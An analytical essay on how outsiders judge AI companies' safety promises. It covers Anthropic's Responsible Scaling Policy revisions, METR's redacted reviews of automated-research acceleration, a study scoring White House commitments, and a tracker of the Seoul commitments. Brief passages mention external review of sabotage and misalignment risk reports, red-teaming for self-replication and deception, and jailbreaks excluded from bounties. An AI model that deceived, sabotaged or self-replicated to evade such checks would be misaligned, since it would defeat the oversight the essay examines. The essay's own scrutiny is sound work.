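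Anthropic dropped the sentence promising to "define ASL-4" in its October 2024 rewrite. A revision in March 2025 described some of the capabilities that would call for more than ASL-3 protection. When an ASL-3 model arrived two months later, the company had still not set out the full protections that would apply beyond that level. Because the sentence was gone, nobody had to decide whether Anthropic had kept the original promise in substance. The answer depends on whether "define ASL-4" meant only the tests for reaching that level or its protections as well.

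Anthropic changed the security standard much closer to its first use. Version 2.2 took effect on May 14, 2025, and on May 22 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. It had never used them before, and did so as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. The earlier standard had covered theft by the company's own employees. Version 2.2 excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have, or can ask for, continuing access to the systems that process model weights. It also excluded insiders working under pressure from a foreign state.

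Anthropic regarded this as a small change. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, was less sure, noting that the company had not explained which systems counted or what fraction of employees had such access. He guessed that a large share of the technical staff might have it. If he was right, the standard no longer covered most of the people best placed to steal the weights.

The new wording is defensible. Stopping a trusted engineer who already has access is far harder than stopping a criminal gang, and the standard did not try to cover states that specifically target the company either. Anthropic may have been correcting a sentence that committed it to more than anyone had intended. But by mid-May it must have known fairly well which thieves its controls could stop, and it needed to be able to say within days that it met ASL-3. Only people inside the company can say whether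 it would have met the standard as it stood on May 13.

### Version 3.0 and the end of the promise to pause

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced most of the structure with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which dropped the commitment to pause. The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), keeps the new design. For each capability threshold, a table lists the company's own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, and its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone.

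The gap between what Anthropic plans to do and what it recommends for developers is wide in places. For AI that automates research, Anthropic plans ambitious security projects, central logs of all critical development work, systematic checks of its models' behaviour and an outside review of its risk reports. It recommends that a developer make a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Under its earlier policy, Anthropic had promised to reduce the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did.

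The new version also calls for Anthropic to publish roadmaps and risk reports regularly. The roadmaps set out public safety goals, which Anthropic says are "not hard commitments" but which it will grade itself on. The risk reports assess how dangerous its current models are and whether the benefits justify the risk. An appendix adds promises that apply only when the company is confident that its competitors are doing the same.

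Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. If a careful company stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gave another reason. He worried that a hard commitment puts pressure on a company to declare that its models lack the capability that would trigger it. Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and was an early advocate of if-then commitments, in which a company promises specific safeguards if its models reach specific capabilities. He wrote for himself and not for the company, though he is hardly a neutral observer, since he is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

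A company might promise to stop if its model can do X before safeguards Y are in place, then learn as the model approaches X that Y will take another year. It can then avoid an embarrassing announcement only by finding that the model can't yet do X, and that finding depends on borderline scores, surveys and expert opinion. The people who run the tests therefore come under pressure to find that the model falls just short. GovAI also noted that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare thresholds reached. On this argument, honestly revising the promise is better than straining to find that it was kept, because the public at least keeps an accurate account of what the models can do.

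Karnofsky also argued that Anthropic had never irrevocably bound itself, since it could always revise the policy, and earlier versions had warned that the company might give up key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. But a critic replying to the copy of Karnofsky's post on LessWrong, an online forum, recalled that in almost every conversation he had had with Anthropic employees on the subject, they told him the policy was an explicit commitment to which he should hold the company, unlike vaguer assurances about not pushing the frontier. He exempted Karnofsky from the complaint. Another commenter pointed out that Karnofsky had written a report with "If-Then Commitments" in the title.

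### Changing a promise and breaking it

A framework that its author may revise can hardly ever bind the author if it is read literally. Anthropic can avoid breaching any clause by removing it before it applies. A reader who judges the company only by the text would therefore find no breach in May 2025 or February 2026. A reader who asks what listeners were entitled to rely on might well find one, at least if employees really did describe the policy as a firm commitment. People chose jobs, and perhaps took positions on legislation, partly because of such assurances.

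In February 2026, Anthropic does not appear to have been about to refuse a pause that the old wording required, so dropping the commitment looks more like withdrawing a promise before it came due than evading an obligation. The May 2025 change to the clause about insiders was far smaller, but the old clause was going to apply within eight days, which makes the change harder to distinguish from a breach.

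Timing alone does not settle the matter, because a company can see a threshold coming long before reaching it. By early 2026, anyone at Anthropic could have guessed that the automation of research was the threshold most likely to cause trouble, and that a promise to pause would soon be expensive to keep. The company knew where its interests would lie, even if it did not know when it would reach the threshold.

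Open revision still has an advantage over what OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex. Anthropic keeps a public list of its policy's versions, most of them with a redline, a copy with the changes marked. A reader can compare the two security standards and see exactly which insiders the later one leaves out. OpenAI's critics had to argue about whether a phrase in one column of a table applied to the next column. Version 3.0 has no redline, perhaps because so little of the old text survived.

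Karnofsky's argument also implies that if the promise to pause pushed the company toward convenient findings, the company should have become more candid in its findings once the promise was gone. The next threshold came into view within months and tested this prediction.

### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic has a capability threshold for AI that automates AI research, because research that speeds itself up could bring on every other danger quickly. Under version 3.4 there are two ways to meet it. The first is that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, and it has two parts:

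- Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall AI capabilities at double the old rate. The old rate means both the rate it would have expected and the fastest it has seen, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to the research.
- It is plausible that the doubling is substantially due to automation, and not to more staff or computing power, so that the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

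Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. Because each year's gain multiplies the last, the yearly increase is squared. In Anthropic's example, the company uses three times the computing power in a year and its algorithms become three times as efficient, so its effective computing power increases by a factor of 9. At double the rate, it would increase by a factor of 9 × 9, or 81.

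The threshold includes a number, but whether it has been met depends on the baseline. In the 2025 version, Anthropic compared progress with the average pace from early 2018 to early 2024, which it put at about 35-fold a year. Now the company has to judge which past period was free of significant help from AI and how fast progress was then. It changed the threshold's wording between its risk reports of February and August 2026, according to the contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026).

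METR had already criticised how the company reached its conclusions on this subject. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined the February risk report, which based its finding about research ability largely on a survey of 16 employees. In the version published in May, METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic's argument also neglected the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

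In its public report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR was allowed to read. The private version's central estimate of the speedup was just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

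The public sentence was true, since an estimate of 1.97 is below a threshold of 2. But one would expect a party with a stake in the answer to round this way. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause six months earlier, so the pause cannot have been the only source of pressure. A company preparing to sell shares to the public has other reasons not to announce that its product may be accelerating beyond anyone's control, and a rating of "low" risk is easier to defend if the threshold has not been reached.

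### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR published two documents on November 5. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) dealt with the August finding. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covered how fast progress had since become.

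METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published evidence is mostly a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

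A judge with only the public evidence could therefore defend a finding above or below two. METR's confidence came largely from material that readers have not seen.

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and forecasts. According to Brinsa, this was more access than METR had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion.

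Anthropic could redact any non-public information on its own authority. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the information could accelerate other AI developers. METR published a table of the topics it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

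McCandlish, the responsible scaling officer, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said they protected commercially sensitive details that could show other laboratories how to go faster. The argument has some force, because publishing methods for faster AI research would be bad for safety as well as for Anthropic's business. But McCandlish's job is to see that the company keeps its promises, and on this question his duty and the company's commercial interest both favored redaction.

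The terms had changed quickly over the previous year. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic had shared drafts both with and without redactions. In a March 2026 review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) assessed five redactions individually and thought that disclosing the redacted passages would not have helped the public much. As late as October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from Anthropic's internal report alone, under terms that let the company veto the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

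So the reviewer with the weakest rights published everything, while the one with much better access published the smallest share of what it knew. This is because a reviewer who has seen training metrics has far more confidential information to protect than one who has seen only a report. Better access improves the reviewer's verdict but makes it harder for anyone else to check.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a closer arrangement in which a METR team would get employee-like access and publish its risk assessments. 春夏冬 (2026), in the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that the team has six people with nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk staff, and that the company cannot veto publication of the risk analysis. A company without a veto over the conclusion may still be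 able to redact the evidence, as the November assessment showed.

### Meeting the threshold by expectation

In the first week of November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On November 6, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) compared the public report with the wording of the policy and wrote that she thought Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not read the unredacted report.

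On November 10 the company amended the filing to say it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

The policy allows the threshold to be declared met on expectation alone, because it says "observe or expect", and the 2025 version had a similar clause about projected progress. Declaring it met on that basis was the more cautious course, since a company that wanted to delay the finding could have waited for observations and cited the uncertainty of public estimates to justify waiting for months.

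Relying on expectation was also more comfortable for Anthropic. It could accept the threshold without accepting that the July models might already have crossed it, which would have meant that its August report was wrong. But the filing left open when the threshold was met. If a forecast is enough, it was met on the day the company first expected progress to double. The August sentence about "not yet by a factor of 2" described progress at the time. The central estimate was just below two and progress was speeding up, so it is hard to believe that nobody at the company already expected to pass two.

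The declaration triggered the planned security work, logging, model assessments and outside review of risk reports, but it did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. Karnofsky would presumably count this as a success, since the company admitted that its models were near a dangerous line once the admission no longer forced a halt. His critics can answer that reaching the line now obliges the company to do much less. The evidence fits both views. Anthropic also announced its finding five days after an outside reviewer had published its own.

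### Doubts about the reviewer

Version 3.4 describes the outside reviewer that Anthropic wants as "expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested". In September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, mostly because it is not disinterested. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared office that hosts some of those employees. It refuses cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth money. METR split off from an organisation funded by Coefficient Giving, a foundation that Karnofsky used to run and whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges also argued that METR's roughly 35 employees could not monitor a company of thousands, and that Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time.

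METR's record since then suggests that the charge of capture was exaggerated. It had already found one of Anthropic's conclusions inadequately supported, and in November, while Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares, METR published a less flattering number than the company's own. It also disclosed awkward facts about itself, such as that one member of the assessment team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. But the objection that METR's access can be revoked still holds, and METR has partly conceded it by noting that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

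In September, Cotra (2026) raised a different difficulty in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argued that talk of verifying and auditing was premature because companies do not make structured safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. Even a fully independent reviewer would have had trouble applying the acceleration threshold, because estimates ran from 1.1 to 2.9 and the baseline was a matter of opinion.

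Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supported the idea that Congress should subpoena Anthropic and read the full report itself. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors. A subpoena would put the evidence before people Anthropic had not chosen and could not dismiss, but they would be much less able than METR to interpret it. The legal duties that apply to Anthropic are in the separate compliance framework it wrote for SB 53.

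On November 18 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). The organisers objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and also cited its February decision to drop its unilateral commitment to pause. Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark signed, along with people who want AI to advance faster. The organisers counted more than a thousand signatures within a week.

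The signatories objected to the change itself, so they did not need to show that Anthropic had broken its policy. Anthropic's defence remains the one it gave in February, that a careful company which stops alone only lets careless ones take the lead. That depends on how rivals would behave, which neither the officer nor METR can check. The signatures are weak evidence about what happened inside the company, because almost none of the signatories could have seen the internal record. They do suggest that many people had taken the 2023 policy as a promise, regardless of Anthropic's right to amend it.

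## The 2023 White House commitments: one set of promises, several scorers

The White House commitments let people judge several companies against the same text, unlike the safety frameworks that OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote for themselves. Seven companies signed the commitments in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. Academics and journalists have since judged whether the signatories kept their word, and have sometimes reached opposite verdicts on the same company.

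The September signatories accepted the White House's three-page *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and scored all sixteen companies. The table gives the number of items and the average score for each commitment, with the open-ended words in quotation marks.

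| Commitment | Items | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming: attack models to find their faults, under a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed" regime | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing: "work toward" sharing news of risks with companies and governments | 4 | 50% |
| Model-weight security: "invest in" safeguards and keep unreleased weights in an "appropriately secure environment" | 3 | 17% |
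| Third-party reporting: "incent" outsiders to find and report weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
| Watermarking: develop "robust" ways to show that AI made a sound or image | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting: describe each "significant" new model, including its "appropriate and inappropriate use" | 7 | 64% |
| Societal risks: "prioritize" research on harms such as bias, and "commit generally to empowering" safety teams | 4 | 55% |
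| Society's challenges: build advanced AI to "help address" problems such as climate change | 3 | 35% |

A judge first has to decide which models the promises cover. Ee and O'Brien point out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the July text covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". That exempted almost every model except a new market leader. The September text covers any model more powerful than the company's own best. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship at the end of 2024, which for Meta was Llama 3.3. Meta had presented that model as a cheaper match for a larger one it already had, so a strict reader could argue that the promises did not require Meta to test or report on it.

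The commitments' end point is also vague. The companies intended them to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. A company accused of breaking one today could say that California's SB 53 or the EU's AI Act has replaced them.

### From eight promises to thirty items

Wang and colleagues took the wording of each item from the commitments themselves. In one sentence of the seventh commitment, for example, companies commit "generally" to stronger trust and safety teams, research on AI safety, progress on privacy, the protection of children and the management of AI's risks. The researchers made an item out of each of these except the last.

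The heading of the same commitment includes research on "avoiding harmful bias and discrimination", but none of the four items covers it. Adobe had published research on fairness in AI but earned no point for it, because the researchers did not count fairness research as safety research.

Companies that signed in September promised that their red-teaming would give "significant attention" to dangers including weapons, hacking and self-replication, "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Wang and colleagues quote this item without the final qualification, probably because they worked from the July document, which they cite. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed on this item. All eight September signatories failed, including Adobe, which could reasonably have said that self-replication is not relevant to an image generator.

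A company passed an item if the researchers found enough evidence in its own public documents, dated no later than December 31, 2024. They read hundreds of these and used the AI search service Perplexity to find more. They excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis, so each company controlled its score through what it chose to publish.

Two of the four researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and item, and each had to support every score with a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363 (75.6%). All four then discussed the other 117 until they agreed on a score. They blamed the disagreements mainly on ambiguous commitments and uneven documentation by the companies.

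The paper calls this agreement substantial, which is generous. About half of the final scores were passes, and two people passing half the items at random would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance agreement, comes to roughly 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 117 disputed scores make up 24% of the total, so the overall average would have been 24 points higher if the discussions had settled them all in the companies' favour than if they had settled them all against the companies.

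The researchers also listed the items first but worked out the criteria for passing each one during scoring, when they noticed that they disagreed. Scorers with no product to release are under much less pressure than a company that sets its criteria this way, but their standards can still drift, and here they were uneven. Meta passed "protect children" because of its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI failed the item on helping citizens understand the technology, even though it had set up a $2 million AI literacy fund with Microsoft, because the fund's description mentioned AI's capabilities but not its nature, limitations and impact.

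### The scores and the disputed average

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 items, or 83%. Anthropic followed with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%, and Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for everyone else. Membership satisfied two items on information sharing, but that can explain only about seven points of the gap.

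Different versions of Wang and colleagues' paper give the overall average as 52, 53 or 54%. The version in the proceedings of a 2025 conference on AI ethics has 54% in the abstract and 53.3% in the results. The preprint, posted in August 2025 and revised in September, has 53% in the abstract and 52.3% in the results, and the NeurIPS conference listing has 52%. The figure to use is 53%, from the results section of the proceedings version, since nothing else in that version supports 54%, although the sixteen company scores in the same section average 52.5%.

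The figure for model-weight security has a similar problem. The average score is 17% in the abstract, with eleven of the sixteen companies at zero, but 22.9% in the results section. With sixteen companies and three items there are 48 possible points, so the two averages correspond to 8 points and 11. The difference probably comes from Palantir, which passes all three security items by default in the preprint's item-by-item table because it does not build frontier models, but fails all three in the preprint's summary grid. Adding its three points raises the average from 17% to 22.9% and leaves ten companies at zero instead of eleven.

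Palantir had no frontier weights to protect, so it neither kept nor broke that promise. Leaving it out gives an average of 18%, which is still poor. Scoring companies on promises that don't apply to them matters far more for watermarking, where it inflates the score. Eight of the sixteen companies passed all four watermarking items because they had no flagship model that makes sounds or images. Adobe and Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI, both scored 37% overall. Adobe earned its four watermarking points by building tools that record where an image came from, while Scale AI got the same four because it had nothing to watermark. Without those items, Scale AI would score 27%.

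Weighting also affects the overall score. Public reporting has seven items and third-party reporting has two, so averaging across items gives public reporting more than three times the influence of third-party reporting. If all eight commitments count equally, the preprint's overall average drops from 52% to 48%.

### One item worked through

The fourth commitment is unusually concrete. Companies promised to set up "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for people who report weaknesses such as unsafe behaviour, "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs", which pay outsiders who report flaws.

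Wang and colleagues scored each half of the sentence as a separate item. Google had extended its existing bounty programme to cover generative AI, so it passed the second item and failed the first. Inflection, a start-up that made a chatbot, had started a new pilot bounty, so it passed the first item, but it failed the second because it had no earlier programme to extend. Each company had done one of the two things the text offers as alternatives, and each scored 50%.

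A single item that followed the "or" would test whether a company rewards outsiders for reporting weaknesses in its AI systems, through a new programme or an old one. On the researchers' evidence, eight of the sixteen companies would pass, and the average for the commitment would rise from 34% to 50%. Google would score 23 out of 29 overall and tie with Anthropic for second place.

A stricter test would also be fair: whether the programme pays for reports of a model behaving unsafely, since the text gives "unsafe behaviors" as its example of a weakness. In July 2024, a year after the first signings, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) from their bounties, and that OpenAI excluded issues with its models altogether. If those exclusions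 still stood at the end of the year, at most four of the sixteen companies, or 25%, would pass.

So the same conduct can score 25%, 34% or 50%, depending on how a conscientious scorer splits one sentence. The text best supports 50%. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who has assessed AI companies' safety work, told Transformer that even a bounty that excludes many model issues "arguably complies with the commitment", although he thought such bounties were weak.

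### Whether silence counts as a breach

The researchers state that a zero in this study means they did not find enough public evidence, and that only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. A company could have kept the other seven without publishing evidence.

How much a company's silence proves depends on what it promised. If it promised to report publicly, silence breaks the promise. Silence about a bounty is strong evidence that there isn't one, because a bounty nobody has heard of cannot attract reports. But a company that protects its model weights very well has good reasons to say little about it. The zeros on model-weight security are therefore the least informative in the study, though they became one of its best-known findings.

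In scoring OpenAI on insider threats, for example, the researchers recorded "No evidence found" of a programme to detect employees who might steal weights. The source listed beside this is a news story headlined "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees". Hiring an investigator is some evidence of a programme, but the rule against press reports excluded it.

There is still a case for the strict rule of giving no credit for silence. For each security item, at least one company met it by publishing something, which suggests that others could say more without helping a thief. If outsiders gave silent companies the benefit of the doubt, a company would do best to say nothing. Wang and colleagues want future commitments to require each company to report what it did, for example six months after signing. A company that stayed silent would then be breaking its own commitment. Until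 then, a scorer should mark these cases "unknown" and publish the number of unknowns beside the score.

Reading only company documents can also produce errors in the company's favour. Salesforce earned its point for protecting children by belonging to a task force, and the source for that membership dates from 2019. Meta earned points for climate research and AI education based on material from 2022. The points are defensible, because the companies were doing what they had promised. But if a company was already doing something before it signed, a point for doing it doesn't show whether the promise changed its behaviour.

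### What the journalists found

For the first anniversary of the commitments in July 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done. Six answered and Inflection did not. She also asked outside researchers to comment. According to the Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024), a summary of her article, she found welcome progress "with big caveats". Companies were doing more red-teaming and watermarking, but it was unclear what the commitments themselves had changed.

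Wang and colleagues reached broadly the same view of the industry, but the method made a large difference for Inflection. The company gave Heikkilä nothing, so her article offered readers little basis for judging it. Wang and colleagues searched its website and gave it 37%. In their published results, only Inflection and Google passed the item on empowering trust and safety teams, while Anthropic and OpenAI failed it. Inflection passed because its documents said that its safety team could block malicious users.

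The verdicts on OpenAI differ most. Wang and colleagues gave it full marks for red-teaming, based on the system card for its o1 model, which described tests on every danger the commitments list. Transformer drew on a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had rushed through its internal tests of an earlier model, GPT-4o, in a week and had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. A whistleblower told the *Post*, "We basically failed at the process."

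Both accounts can be true. They concern different models, and the academics excluded the kind of evidence that Transformer used. They also measured different things, since a yes-or-no item on red-teaming establishes that a company did some, while the whistleblower complained that OpenAI did it too fast to be useful. Insiders are often the only people who know whether testing was too rushed, although one anonymous insider may be wrong or hold a grudge.

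The two also contradict each other on OpenAI's bug bounty. Transformer reported that the bounty excluded model issues, while Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI the point because it had "expanded their bug bounty to include model issues". A policy change between July and December 2024 would explain this, but the researchers' source is OpenAI's 2023 announcement of the programme, which predates Transformer's article. One of the two verdicts is probably wrong, and readers can check because both cite their evidence. Transformer also disclosed that its writer's partner worked at Google DeepMind.

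The scorers agreed on other points. Transformer reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, and both companies failed the academics' item on the coverage of red-teaming, partly for that reason. Meta told Transformer that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor of self-replication. The yes-or-no item requires a pass or fail but doesn't settle whether such testing amounts to "significant attention" to self-replication.

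### Taking companies at their word

The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, chose the opposite rule about trust. Its 2025 report, *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI*, rates a different pledge, the AI Elections Accord, in which 27 companies promised in February 2024 to combat deceptive AI content in elections. But when the center emailed companies that had signed both pledges, it also asked about the White House commitments. It published the replies, so the report is a useful test of what self-reported evidence can show.

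The Brennan Center accepted every claim as true. Its top grade is "commitment met per self-report", its middle grade covers partial evidence, and its lowest covers both companies that failed to keep a promise and companies that said nothing about it. According to the methodological appendix of its *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), 65.5% of the lowest grades went to companies that had filed no report. A reader who sees only the colour of the cell cannot tell whether a company broke its promise or just didn't report. The centre did have a "not applicable" grade, so a chip designer such as Arm neither gained nor lost from promises about content it does not host. Wang and colleagues would have avoided the trouble over Palantir and Scale AI with the same grade.

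Companies had three chances to report: a letter from Senator Mark Warner, a progress update on the accord's website and the centre's own request, which twelve companies answered. The centre based its overall rating on each company's best result for each promise. Google said in its progress update that it supported media literacy, and the centre rated its promise to educate the public as partly met. In its reply to Warner, Google described a €25 million investment in media literacy and information panels for voters, and the centre rated the same promise as met. The centre applied the same standard both times, so the rating rose because Google gave more detail in its reply to Warner.

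The published replies on the White House commitments vary just as much. Google addressed the commitments one by one. Under information sharing, it listed its contributions to public guidance and benchmarks, and its signature on the 2024 Seoul commitments. Wang and colleagues would have given no credit for these, since they counted only information that goes beyond what a company makes public. They gave Google credit for sharing information with other companies because it belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, which Google mentioned under a different commitment.

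Amazon (2025) replied in general terms, without numbering its answers. It wrote that it had worked with other companies on ways to red-team its Nova models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks and for deception. Wang and colleagues had given Amazon a zero on external red-teaming because they found no evidence of it. Amazon's email came four weeks after their cut-off date, and they might not have accepted it anyway. But the zero looks like a mistake, because elsewhere in their table they note that Amazon reported using external red-teaming without giving the results.

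Under the Brennan Center's rule, a company can raise its grade with a confident letter that nobody checks, while the academics' rule makes a company look negligent if it does the work without publicising it. Salesforce, for instance, claimed credit for its bug bounty, but Wang and colleagues rejected the claim because the company had not said that the programme covered its AI systems. The Brennan Center recognised the weakness of its own method and proposed that signatories to future accords pay into a common fund for independent audits, with a board of outside experts supervising the auditors.

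### What political promise trackers do with vague promises

People who track politicians' promises have dealt with this problem for longer. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, has rated presidents' campaign promises since Barack Obama took office. It lists only promises with verifiable outcomes, and it rates what happened, not how hard the president tried. It has a middle rating, "Compromise", between "Promise Kept" and "Promise Broken", and it labels unfinished promises separately.

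Political scientists filter in much the same way. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed, Naurin and colleagues, 2017) combined more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in twelve countries. Researchers in this field count a statement as a pledge only if they could establish whether the promised action or outcome occurred. A promise to cut a tax by a given amount qualifies, but a promise to stand up for families does not. Any agreement between coders in these studies therefore applies to promises that passed this filter, and is weak evidence of how well people would agree on "empowering trust and safety teams".

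The evidence on raters who face vaguer material is less encouraging. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim 2018) compared the ratings that PolitiFact and the *Washington Post* Fact Checker gave to politicians' statements. Only about one statement in ten was rated by both outlets, and on those their kappa was 0.52. The fact-checkers were judging whether statements were true, not whether promises were kept, but their level of agreement was almost the same as that of the two people who scored the White House commitments. Even experienced raters who have no stake in the result and work carefully from public evidence differ on a good share of hard cases.

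PolitiFact's filter, applied to the White House text, would keep the promises about bounties, model reports and a programme for detecting insider threats. It would drop most of the seventh commitment and the general promise to "invest in" security. Raters would agree more often, but companies would learn that they can't be marked down for a promise that is vague enough. Wang and colleagues kept the vague items and passed companies that had taken some constructive step, which is almost as lenient. A scorer could instead keep every promise and label the vague ones untestable, so that vague drafting would show up in a company's record.

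## The Seoul commitments: watchdogs, an expert panel and a dispute over Google's Gemini

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Unlike the White House commitments, which had listed things for companies to do, these mainly required each company to write its own safety framework by a deadline and then follow it. Anyone judging compliance therefore had to decide what counted as a framework before asking whether the company had followed it. Campaign groups did most of the judging, with help from a panel of experts and, in one case, about sixty British politicians.

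### What the companies promised

The deadline was the next summit, which opened in Paris on February 10, 2025. The UK government said each framework would explain at what level severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated", would be "deemed intolerable", and how the company would stay below that level. In the most extreme circumstances, a company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

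Each company decides for itself whether that last promise applies, despite its absolute wording. It sets its own thresholds, taking advice from governments and others "as appropriate", and judges whether its mitigations are adequate, so it can avoid the extreme case by finding that its safeguards work.

Other paragraphs also leave companies discretion. In *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, an online copy of the text, companies promise to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider the results of outside evaluations, again "as appropriate". Paragraph VIII commits them to explain "how, if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in the assessment, so a company that lets no outsider test its models can keep this promise by saying so.

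The text names nobody to judge whether a company has kept its commitments. The UK government hosts the official copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and added new signatories three days before the deadline, but the commitments gave it no power to rule on compliance.

### The Midas Project's tracker

Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), the watchdog that a year later accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, announced the results of its Seoul Commitment Tracker. It had graded each of the sixteen companies by comparing what they had published with the components of the promise. Ten companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every component. Six received an F, and Anthropic had the highest grade, a B-.

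If ten companies fell short, the other six did everything the text asked, yet none of them earned better than a B-. The grades therefore measured how good the frameworks were as well as whether the companies had kept the promise. The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete in all the frameworks, including OpenAI's and Microsoft's. The criticism is fair, but a company can write a vague threshold without breaking a promise that never said how precise thresholds had to be. In Homewood and colleagues' terms, the tracker combined a compliance review with an adequacy review, and a single letter can't show which of the two a company failed.

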